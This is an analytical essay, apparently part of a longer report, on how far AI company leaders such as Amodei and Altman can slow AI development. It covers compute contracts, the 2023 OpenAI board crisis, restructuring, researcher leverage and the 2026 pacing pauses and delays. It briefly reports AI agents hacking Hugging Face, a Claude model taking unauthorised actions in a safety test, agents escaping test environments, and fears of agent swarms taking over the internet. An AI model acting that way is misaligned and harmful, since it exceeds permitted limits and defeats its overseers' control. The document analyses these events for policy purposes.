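Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that Anthropic has $518 billion of commitments, and that it cannot cancel about 80 per cent of them or must pay whether or not it uses the computing. That is about $414 billion, or $41 billion a year if the payments are even, while its revenue in the first half of 2026 was running at about $33 billion a year. Anyone who replaced Amodei would inherit those bills and would need roughly the growth he had planned for. The person who negotiates such contracts therefore has more influence over how fast a company expands than a successor running it two years later.

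Many of the investors are also suppliers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI's March round, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia sell OpenAI computing power or chips, so they gain from its growth as sellers and owners. Amazon will invest $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares in November to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic 2026). Those shares carry no votes on ordinary matters, but the buyers can still bargain over supply contracts.

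A company can protect itself against any one supplier by buying from several. OpenAI (2026) lists Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google among its cloud providers, so no single provider could easily shut the company down. OpenAI depended far more on Microsoft in 2023.

The need for so much computing is partly a choice. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that it needed Microsoft's computing power for commercial products but not necessarily for its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She has a point if the mission is to do safety research or advise governments. But a company that wants to study or sell the most capable models has to pay for them, and all the leading developers have chosen to do so.

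Investors have also refused an AI chief executive money. In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI later cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, had secured only about $11 billion by December, and had put off its flotation until 2027. In July OpenAI had forecast that it would use up $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). It started 2026 with about $40 billion and raised commitments of $122 billion in March, so it would still need about $116 billion even if the forecast holds.

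### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI was a charity that controlled a business. Investors in the business had no say in choosing the charity's directors, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. The six directors were the chief executive Sam Altman, the board's chairman Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Four directors could dismiss the chief executive.

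Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose, and testimony in the case has made much of the board's reasoning public. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he says he wrote a 52-page memo at the request of the three independent directors. In the memo, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to those directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would put an end to the discussions if he learned of them.

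Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of what she told him. Murati made similar complaints herself at the 2026 trial, testifying that Altman said opposite things to different people (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" that included Altman resisting their oversight (CBS News). Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and testified that the board had given him little justification for it (Quartz, 2026).

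On Friday, November 17, 2023, the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned from the company that day. Murati became interim chief executive, and two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

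Late on Sunday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group. On Monday most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI, so the signers risked little by threatening to leave. They also stood to lose money if Altman stayed away, because his removal had put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead the purchase, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

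OpenAI's executives told the directors that without Altman the company would be destroyed, which would go against its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner replying, in effect, that destroying it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed and told the trial he had signed the letter to try to save the company. Late on November 21, the board gave in and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

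The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the reviewers concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Stokel-Walker notes that they attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. OpenAI published only a summary, and the directors who received the review held their seats because of the settlement that reinstated Altman.

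### Whether staff and investors needed Altman himself

OpenAI's employees and investors overruled the board, which was formally in charge, but they did so to bring back Sam Altman in particular. Some people take this as proof that nobody could have replaced him. If employees and investors had wanted only a competent executive who would keep OpenAI growing, they could have kept Murati, who was already doing the job and knew the company well.

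The number of signatures overstates how many employees thought Altman irreplaceable, because a threat to leave can spread among people who don't share the original reason for it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will start a riot alone, a second will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on, so all 100 end up rioting. If the second person waits for two rioters instead, the riot stops at one person, although the other 99 people are the same.

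OpenAI's employees were in a similar position. Once most of their colleagues had signed the letter, even researchers who thought little of Altman had reason to sign, because otherwise there might be no company left to work for. Murati and Sutskever signed although they had supplied the case against him. The executives' prediction that OpenAI would be destroyed was therefore partly self-fulfilling. It was about what would happen if everyone left at once, not about how well Murati or Shear would have run the company if the staff had stayed.

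The directors' own choices also affected the result. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. A more skilful board might have kept Altman out by preparing Microsoft, giving the staff its reasons, and finding a successor the staff respected before announcing anything. The week would then have been evidence that boards control AI companies.

Replacing Altman could have made a large difference, because some of the likely replacements differed from him. Shear had publicly argued that year for slowing AI development considerably. The board also approached Anthropic. *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* (Drew) reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic at first showed "excitement" about a merger, which might have put Amodei in charge of both companies. Toner has denied his claim that other directors supported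 a merger (Marketing AI Institute). In the same deposition, Sutskever expected less variety among leaders in the long run, because whoever ends up in charge of very advanced AI will probably be good at wielding power. He thought choosing among such people would be like choosing among politicians.

Shear was chief executive for about three days and spent much of that time negotiating Altman's return. His brief tenure is weak evidence that investors would remove a cautious executive. The staff objected to him because he was not Altman and because a board they distrusted had chosen him. Nobody found out how the staff or Microsoft would have reacted if he had kept the job and slowed training.

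The episode is therefore better evidence of limits on boards than on chief executives. Staff and investors wanted Altman back, and he wanted to return, so they never had to stop him from doing anything. Many of them might have opposed him if he had come back and announced a two-year halt to training. His dismissal lasted only four days, but the change it caused in the board lasted much longer. Three directors lost their seats, including those who had objected to Altman's resistance to oversight.

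### OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

OpenAI's investors had reasons to want a different structure even before the crisis. The old one capped their profits, at 100 times the original investment for the first investors, and left control with a charity that had no duty to them. In October 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for it back if OpenAI did not convert its business within two years. SoftBank later agreed to arrange up to $40 billion, but could reduce this to $20 billion if the conversion was not complete by the end of 2025.

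In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. Its non-profit parent would have given up control in return for shares, and would have spent the proceeds on charitable work. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the plan. After talks with Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control.

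The restructuring went through that October. Investors got ordinary shares without a cap on profits, while the non-profit kept control of the company's board. The conditions agreed with the attorneys general require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security.

Investors got most of the financial terms they wanted. They did not get an end to the charity's control, but they kept investing. This is better evidence of a limit on a chief executive than the events of 2023, because Altman had supported the plan that the two attorneys general changed. They probably had some choice about how hard to press, although any attorney general would have had to ask what a charity was giving away and for how much.

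Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies charities, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals did. She also worries about the directors who sit on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its own board. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

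The foundation's directors have much the same legal power over Altman that the old board had. If they dismissed him, they would again need enough staff to stay and enough suppliers to keep delivering. That would be easier in some ways than in 2023, because OpenAI now buys computing from several companies and its workforce has grown so much that a single employer would struggle to absorb it over a weekend. The attorneys general could also help enforce the agreement in court, but a court could not make researchers stay. More money is also at risk. In 2026 Sutskever valued his stake at about $7 billion, two years after leaving the company (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

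### Researchers who can leave or refuse

In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that people who care about AI's future should focus more on researchers and less on chief executives. Very few people can push models beyond the existing frontier. One expert put the number who knew how to build a state-of-the-art model at about 100, and the best earned $5 million a year or more. These researchers take years to train, so a company that loses many of them at once cannot quickly replace them. They also know which safeguards are likely to work.

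Staff have sometimes changed company policy. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned over it. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. In 2024 OpenAI dropped terms that let it cancel departing employees' shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The reversal took days, and OpenAI gave up very little by making it.

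Google withdrew its promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and later signed one of the Pentagon's 2026 agreements on classified use. The staff of 2018 had changed what Google did for several years, until competition for military contracts, new managers or a different political mood reversed the change.

The venture capitalist concedes that an employee may be unable to stop a release alone, that executives control the budgets, and that people who resign over a company's direction are replaced, often by others with similar views. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's main team on the long-term control of AI, both left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and continued releasing models. In 2025 Meta offered researchers at other companies pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars or more and hired several from OpenAI, which again continued releasing models.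 Leaving may hurt an employer more when the researcher joins or starts a rival, as Anthropic's founders did, but that can also speed up the race between AI companies.

Researchers may also want the same things as the chief executive. They own shares, and many joined because they wanted to build powerful AI. In the largest known use of their collective power, OpenAI's staff demanded that the company bring back its chief executive and remove the directors who were meant to supervise him. But staff might not always side with management. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that employees may leave if they come to think the company is not living up to its values. Many of its 5,300 employees joined because of its stated concern for safety. That probably makes it harder for Amodei to abandon safety work and easier for him to defend a delay.

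The Brookings argument partly supports the claim that AI depends on few people, because a few hundred researchers are a small group to have so much influence over a large industry. But they hold most of that influence as a group, so replacing any one of them would usually change little, unless that person could persuade others to act together. Their leverage may also be temporary. If AI models take over more of the research, as Anthropic's measurements suggest they are doing, researchers' threats to leave will matter less, and whoever controls the models and the computing budget will have fewer people to persuade.

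### Trillions of dollars and founders' votes

Amodei has described how investors oppose anyone who favours restraint. In an interview, he called a pause in AI impossible, partly because geopolitical adversaries would carry on, and said he had "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me" for proposing much less than a pause.

The sum is not absurd, since Nvidia alone was worth about $4 trillion in late November 2026. But the owners of those trillions do not act together, and most have no power over Anthropic. A chipmaker's shareholders cannot dismiss Amodei, but they can pay for lobbying, as some investors and executives do. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation. Amodei's description therefore fits attempts to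 slow the whole industry by law better than a decision inside his own company. He also has an interest in describing himself as constrained, because that excuses him for carrying on.

Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, report that one purpose of the founders' special voting share was to protect them from shareholders. Investors can still pay less for a company they cannot control. Before the flotation, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion, with or without such a discount.

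Voting control protects a founder less when the company is running out of money. Travis Kalanick and his allies controlled most of the votes at Uber in June 2017, when five large investors demanded that he step down as chief executive. Uber was losing billions of dollars a year and would need more capital, and he resigned within a day. Adam Neumann had majority control of the office company WeWork in 2019. When public investors would not pay close to the price he wanted for its shares, WeWork faced a cash shortage, and he gave up both his job and his majority.

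Mark Zuckerberg had a similar voting majority at Meta. In 2022 its shares fell by more than 60 per cent while he spent over $10 billion on virtual reality. He cut 11,000 jobs that November, after an investor had publicly called for cuts, but he kept his post and went on funding the project. Unlike Kalanick and Neumann, he did not need new money, because Meta made large profits.

Anthropic's position has been closer to Meta's since its flotation. People who buy new shares can sell them but cannot ask the company for their money back. The $118 billion Anthropic received would cover nearly three years of its unavoidable computing payments, even with no revenue. A chief executive therefore has most freedom just after raising a large sum, and least when the next round is due. Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run ten days after the flotation closed. Altman would have found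 that much harder in the same week, when he was still trying to raise the last $9 billion of a funding round on a forecast that revenue would triple.

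## The 2026 attempts to slow AI development

Amodei could delay a training run in November 2026, but a delay at one company does not necessarily slow AI development as a whole. In the five months before his announcement, people at most of the leading American developers said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. They called their aim pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Several of the most powerful people in the industry wanted this at the same time, or said they did, so those months were a test of whether individuals can change the pace of AI.

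### The staff statement and the first pauses

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They included Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

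After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, although smaller ones continued.

On August 7 OpenAI also concluded that its unreleased model Astra might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach the level its safety framework calls critical. It slowed the model's release, as *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that day. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that level. OpenAI could have rewritten the framework, as Anthropic had rewritten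 its own promise in February, but while the rule stood, almost any chief executive would have had to pause. The interruption was short. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), published five weeks later on September 11, mentions Astra's launch.

The new safeguards may have delayed OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. The company estimates that monitoring its models adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work being monitored. With the same number of chips, it can do only five-sixths as much of that work, a loss of two months' work over a year. OpenAI can buy more chips, and it monitors only some of its work this way, so the delay to its models is probably much shorter than two months.

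*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Some people in the industry credited the staff statement with both companies' pauses. The incidents are a simpler explanation, at least for OpenAI, because Altman was already attributing its pause to the Hugging Face attack while people were still signing the statement.

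### Amodei's September essay and the replies

In the second week of September, the argument moved from staff to chief executives. On Thursday, September 10, Jensen Huang publicly disagreed with the calls for a slowdown, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). The next day, Bloomberg reported that Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. On Saturday, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down.

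Amodei gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He thought that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of safety research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

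Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own. The first was to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Parekh explains that Amodei preferred "checkpoints" based on what a model can do. For example, a model able to break out of common test environments would need its alignment certified before release. The third step was to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought a ban on using AI for biological weapons was feasible, but that a full pause was unlikely any time soon.

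According to Parekh, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all publicly agreed by that night, although Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) dates Altman's statement to the Sunday. Altman accepted that a shift towards safety would have drawbacks. Agreeing required little of them, though, since Amodei had not asked any of them to stop a particular training run.

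Huang spoke two days before the essay appeared, so he was responding to general talk of a slowdown rather than to the essay. Nvidia's sales give him an interest in fast growth. But slowing development need not reduce demand for chips, because a company that does less research can use the same chips to serve customers.

According to Parekh, the American and Chinese governments both left the matter to the companies, and Chinese leaders acknowledge AI's dangers while the country's developers keep releasing models. Amodei had offered Beijing little in return for slowing down. He wanted to keep advanced chips away from China so that American companies would have a large enough lead to use some of it for safety work. He welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House set up with China later that month, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

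The White House Accord of September 29 didn't either. In October Altman described to OpenAI's employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would find it hard to get other developers to agree on one. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Google kept up frequent updates during the year, and that Anthropic itself released new models in September, October and November. Releases reveal little about what a company is training, so some training runs may have gone more slowly than these dates suggest. But OpenAI's only known substantial halts began before the essay.

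### The delay that Anthropic announced in November

Amodei's second essay appeared on November 30. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to make its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, harder to steal. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

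Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security, after moving dozens in earlier months. It had held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

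Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this was a real sacrifice. One reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post that quotes the announcement, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone inside would probably expose it. That is plausible, but it is a weak check, because employees would need to know what the company would otherwise have done with its chips, and many of them wouldn't.

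Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is poor evidence that investors liked the delay, because the stock was volatile. Anthropic had sold its shares at $83, and they had reached $115 during trading before falling on November 24 to $76, nearly 12 per cent below the previous day's close. *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (Inquisitr, 2026) identifies no clear cause for that fall. Rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption also circulated over the weekend before the essay.

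EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) had already reported on November 19 that Anthropic disclosed what was apparently the same delay in its prospectus. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and hurt its revenue.

That disclosure is better evidence about investors than the rise on November 30, because buyers could already read about the delay when they put $81 billion into the flotation (figure from Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). They evidently found a delay of that length tolerable, though they might have felt differently about a year-long delay.

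### Why six weeks became two or three days

Amodei wrote that a six-week delay is "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the next day the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

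The model treats AI research as a feedback loop in which researchers and computing power produce better AI, which then does more of the research. The inputs are uncertain, so the model gives a wide range of possible delays, and the median is the middle estimate.

Lifland also estimated how waiting periods would affect two milestones. The earlier one would be an AI that matches the best people at AI research and could therefore fully automate it. The later one would be an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work. The last row of the table comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), an earlier proposal by the same group to limit the share of computing that companies spend on making AI more capable.

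| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
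| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | The intelligence explosion, when automated research makes progress extremely fast | About a year |

The figure in the top row is small largely because Anthropic's other research continued, so it does not prove that rivals cancel whatever one leader does. While pretraining waits, the company can still test new methods on small models and give its existing models further training. The run postponed from November to January will benefit from what researchers learn during those six weeks. If Anthropic had stopped all its research for that time, the delay could have been much longer even with the same rivals.

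Amodei concedes part of this, writing in a footnote quoted by Rojas that smaller-scale research will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Lifland's estimate of two or three days is about 6 per cent of six weeks, which implies that nearly all of the delay disappears. The two men may be measuring different things. Amodei seems to mean the date of Anthropic's next model, whereas Lifland estimates when AI becomes dangerous, which depends on much besides one pretraining run. Lifland does think his figure is slightly too low.

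### Why a waiting period costs more

A waiting period works differently because it interrupts the feedback loop each time. Researchers always have to use an assistant that is two weeks older than the best one available. Suppose that research speed would otherwise grow at a steady rate *b*, so that multiplying it by *R* takes a time of ln(*R*)/*b*. A short wait *w* reduces the growth rate to about *b*(1 − *bw*). The time then rises to about ln(*R*)/*b* + *w* ln(*R*), so

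*delay ≈ waiting period × ln(final research speed / starting research speed)*

With a 14-day wait, the delay is about ten days when research has become twice as fast, and 29 days when it has become eight times as fast. This calculation is far cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, but it gives delays of a similar size. It also shows why the later milestone moves further. As research gets faster, a company gives up more progress by using an old model for two weeks.

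In the formula, waiting periods cause a long delay only if AI greatly accelerates research. Anyone who expects shortages of chips or data to limit progress should expect a shorter delay from the same rule, but would also have less need for one. Lifland warns that the figures are highly uncertain, and calls it generous to assume that companies would apply the 60-to-90-day rule to every small improvement. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company could improve a model in small steps and use each new version immediately.

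Anthropic could probably keep its 14-day wait without losing its place, because a four-week delay is shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. But a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could easily exceed Anthropic's lead, and rivals that did not wait would then overtake it. This may be why Amodei adopted the short wait alone and asked for a law to impose the longer one.

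### What an industry-wide cap might buy

Larsen and Dean propose that each AI company publish how it divides its computing among customers, safety and capabilities research, and that an independent auditor check the figures. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, classify each by whether it helps to make AI more capable, and add up the hours. Companies would then limit capabilities research to 15 per cent of their computing. In the proposal's example, a company starts at 64 per cent, so the cap would cut its computing for capabilities research by more than three-quarters.

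Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. That is well over 100 times the two or three days from Anthropic's delay, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of covering the industry instead of one company, because the cap also restricts nearly all capabilities research instead of one training run.

If Anthropic adopted the cap alone, it could delay the frontier only by about the length of its lead, which is a few months at most. One leading company could therefore cause perhaps a quarter of the year's delay, and the rest would require the other companies to join in.

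The estimate comes from people who want AI to slow down and who expect very rapid progress if it doesn't. They also admit that the line between safety and capabilities research is often unclear. A company could label capabilities experiments as safety work, and an auditor might struggle to prove otherwise. Larsen and Dean also don't think a year would be enough, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

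Amodei thinks that limits on computing are easier to evade than checkpoints based on a model's abilities. Lifland disagrees. If Congress writes a law that follows Amodei on this point, his opinion could have a larger effect on the pace of AI than his own company's delay. No such law existed by early December, so this remains speculation.

### How much of the delay depended on Amodei

Amodei's replacement would likely have been another founder, and several of the other founders had also signed the July statement. Anthropic had promised in early September to say more about how it would contribute to pacing. A replacement would therefore quite likely have delayed the run too, perhaps by three weeks or by nine. The November 19 protest against the company, which Nolan describes, cannot have caused the decision, because the prospectus had already disclosed the decision by then.

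The best available estimate is that going ahead in November would have brought dangerous capabilities forward by two or three days. If there was a one-in-three chance (an invented figure) that a replacement would have gone ahead, then having Amodei in the post delayed those capabilities by about 20 hours on average. The effect on safety might be greater, because six more weeks of security work and 100 more people could prevent a theft of the new model, which would matter far more than a few days' delay. Nobody has estimated how much they reduce that risk.

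The brief postponement may carry over to later models, but the rest is easier to undo. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment and can end it at any time. Lifland's figures of two and four weeks apply only if companies keep up the wait throughout the period when AI accelerates its own development. Companies would lose the most progress per day of waiting during that period, so a chief executive would be most tempted to drop the rule then. Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause before it had to keep it.

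Amodei's wider influence may instead be speeding up AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by trying to lead, Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. If the company's success has brought advanced AI forward by even a few weeks, a six-week delay to one training run has not offset that.

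### Whether the essay moved rivals

Amodei could still have had a much larger effect by changing what other chief executives did. Three rivals agreed within about a day of his September call for a slowdown, which looks like persuasion, but they had all said similar things before. OpenAI's August post had the word "pacing" in its title, and Altman had discussed a joint pause with staff before the essay came out. Stephanie Chan, a Google scientist who signed the July statement, had already named Hassabis among the leaders who supported being able to slow down. Musk had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

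All four men had also watched the same agents break out of the same test. If that alarmed each of them separately, they would have agreed even if Amodei had written nothing. The quick replies fit this explanation, because people who already agree can say so at once, while persuasion usually takes longer. But a chief executive who privately disagreed might also have said yes quickly to avoid looking reckless two months after the Hugging Face attack, and in that case the essay did put pressure on him.

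A third possibility is that each leader was willing to speak but did not want to go first. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the staff statement partly because it would let everyone know that others saw a possible need for coordination. An essay by a leading chief executive could let his rivals know the same thing. He would then probably deserve only a little credit for the timing, because Altman was already talking to his staff and somebody else might well have gone first within weeks.

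Private records from before September 12 would be the most useful evidence of whether the essay was needed. It was mostly unnecessary if OpenAI or Google had already drafted plans for a coordinated slowdown, but it was needed if executives dropped their objections after reading it. Such records sometimes become public, as records about the OpenAI board did through Musk's lawsuit.

The specific measures rivals adopt are another clue to whether they were following Amodei or reacting to the accidents. A company reacting to the Hugging Face attack would improve its monitoring and isolate its test environments, as OpenAI did in August. A company following Amodei would be more likely to copy his arrangement, which gives evaluators employee-like access and lets them publish without the company's editorial control. This evidence is hard to interpret after September 29, because the White House Accord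 also called for independent evaluators. A rival that admitted them in October or November might have been following Amodei, trying to please Trump, or responding to the accidents.

The November essay is a cleaner test of Amodei's influence, because a 14-day wait is unusual and no law or accord requires it. It was too early to expect a result five days after the announcement. If OpenAI or Google adopts a similar wait, and no new accident or government request explains it, Amodei will probably have persuaded them. Praise from a rival that still uses each new model for research on the day it is ready would not be evidence that he had persuaded it.
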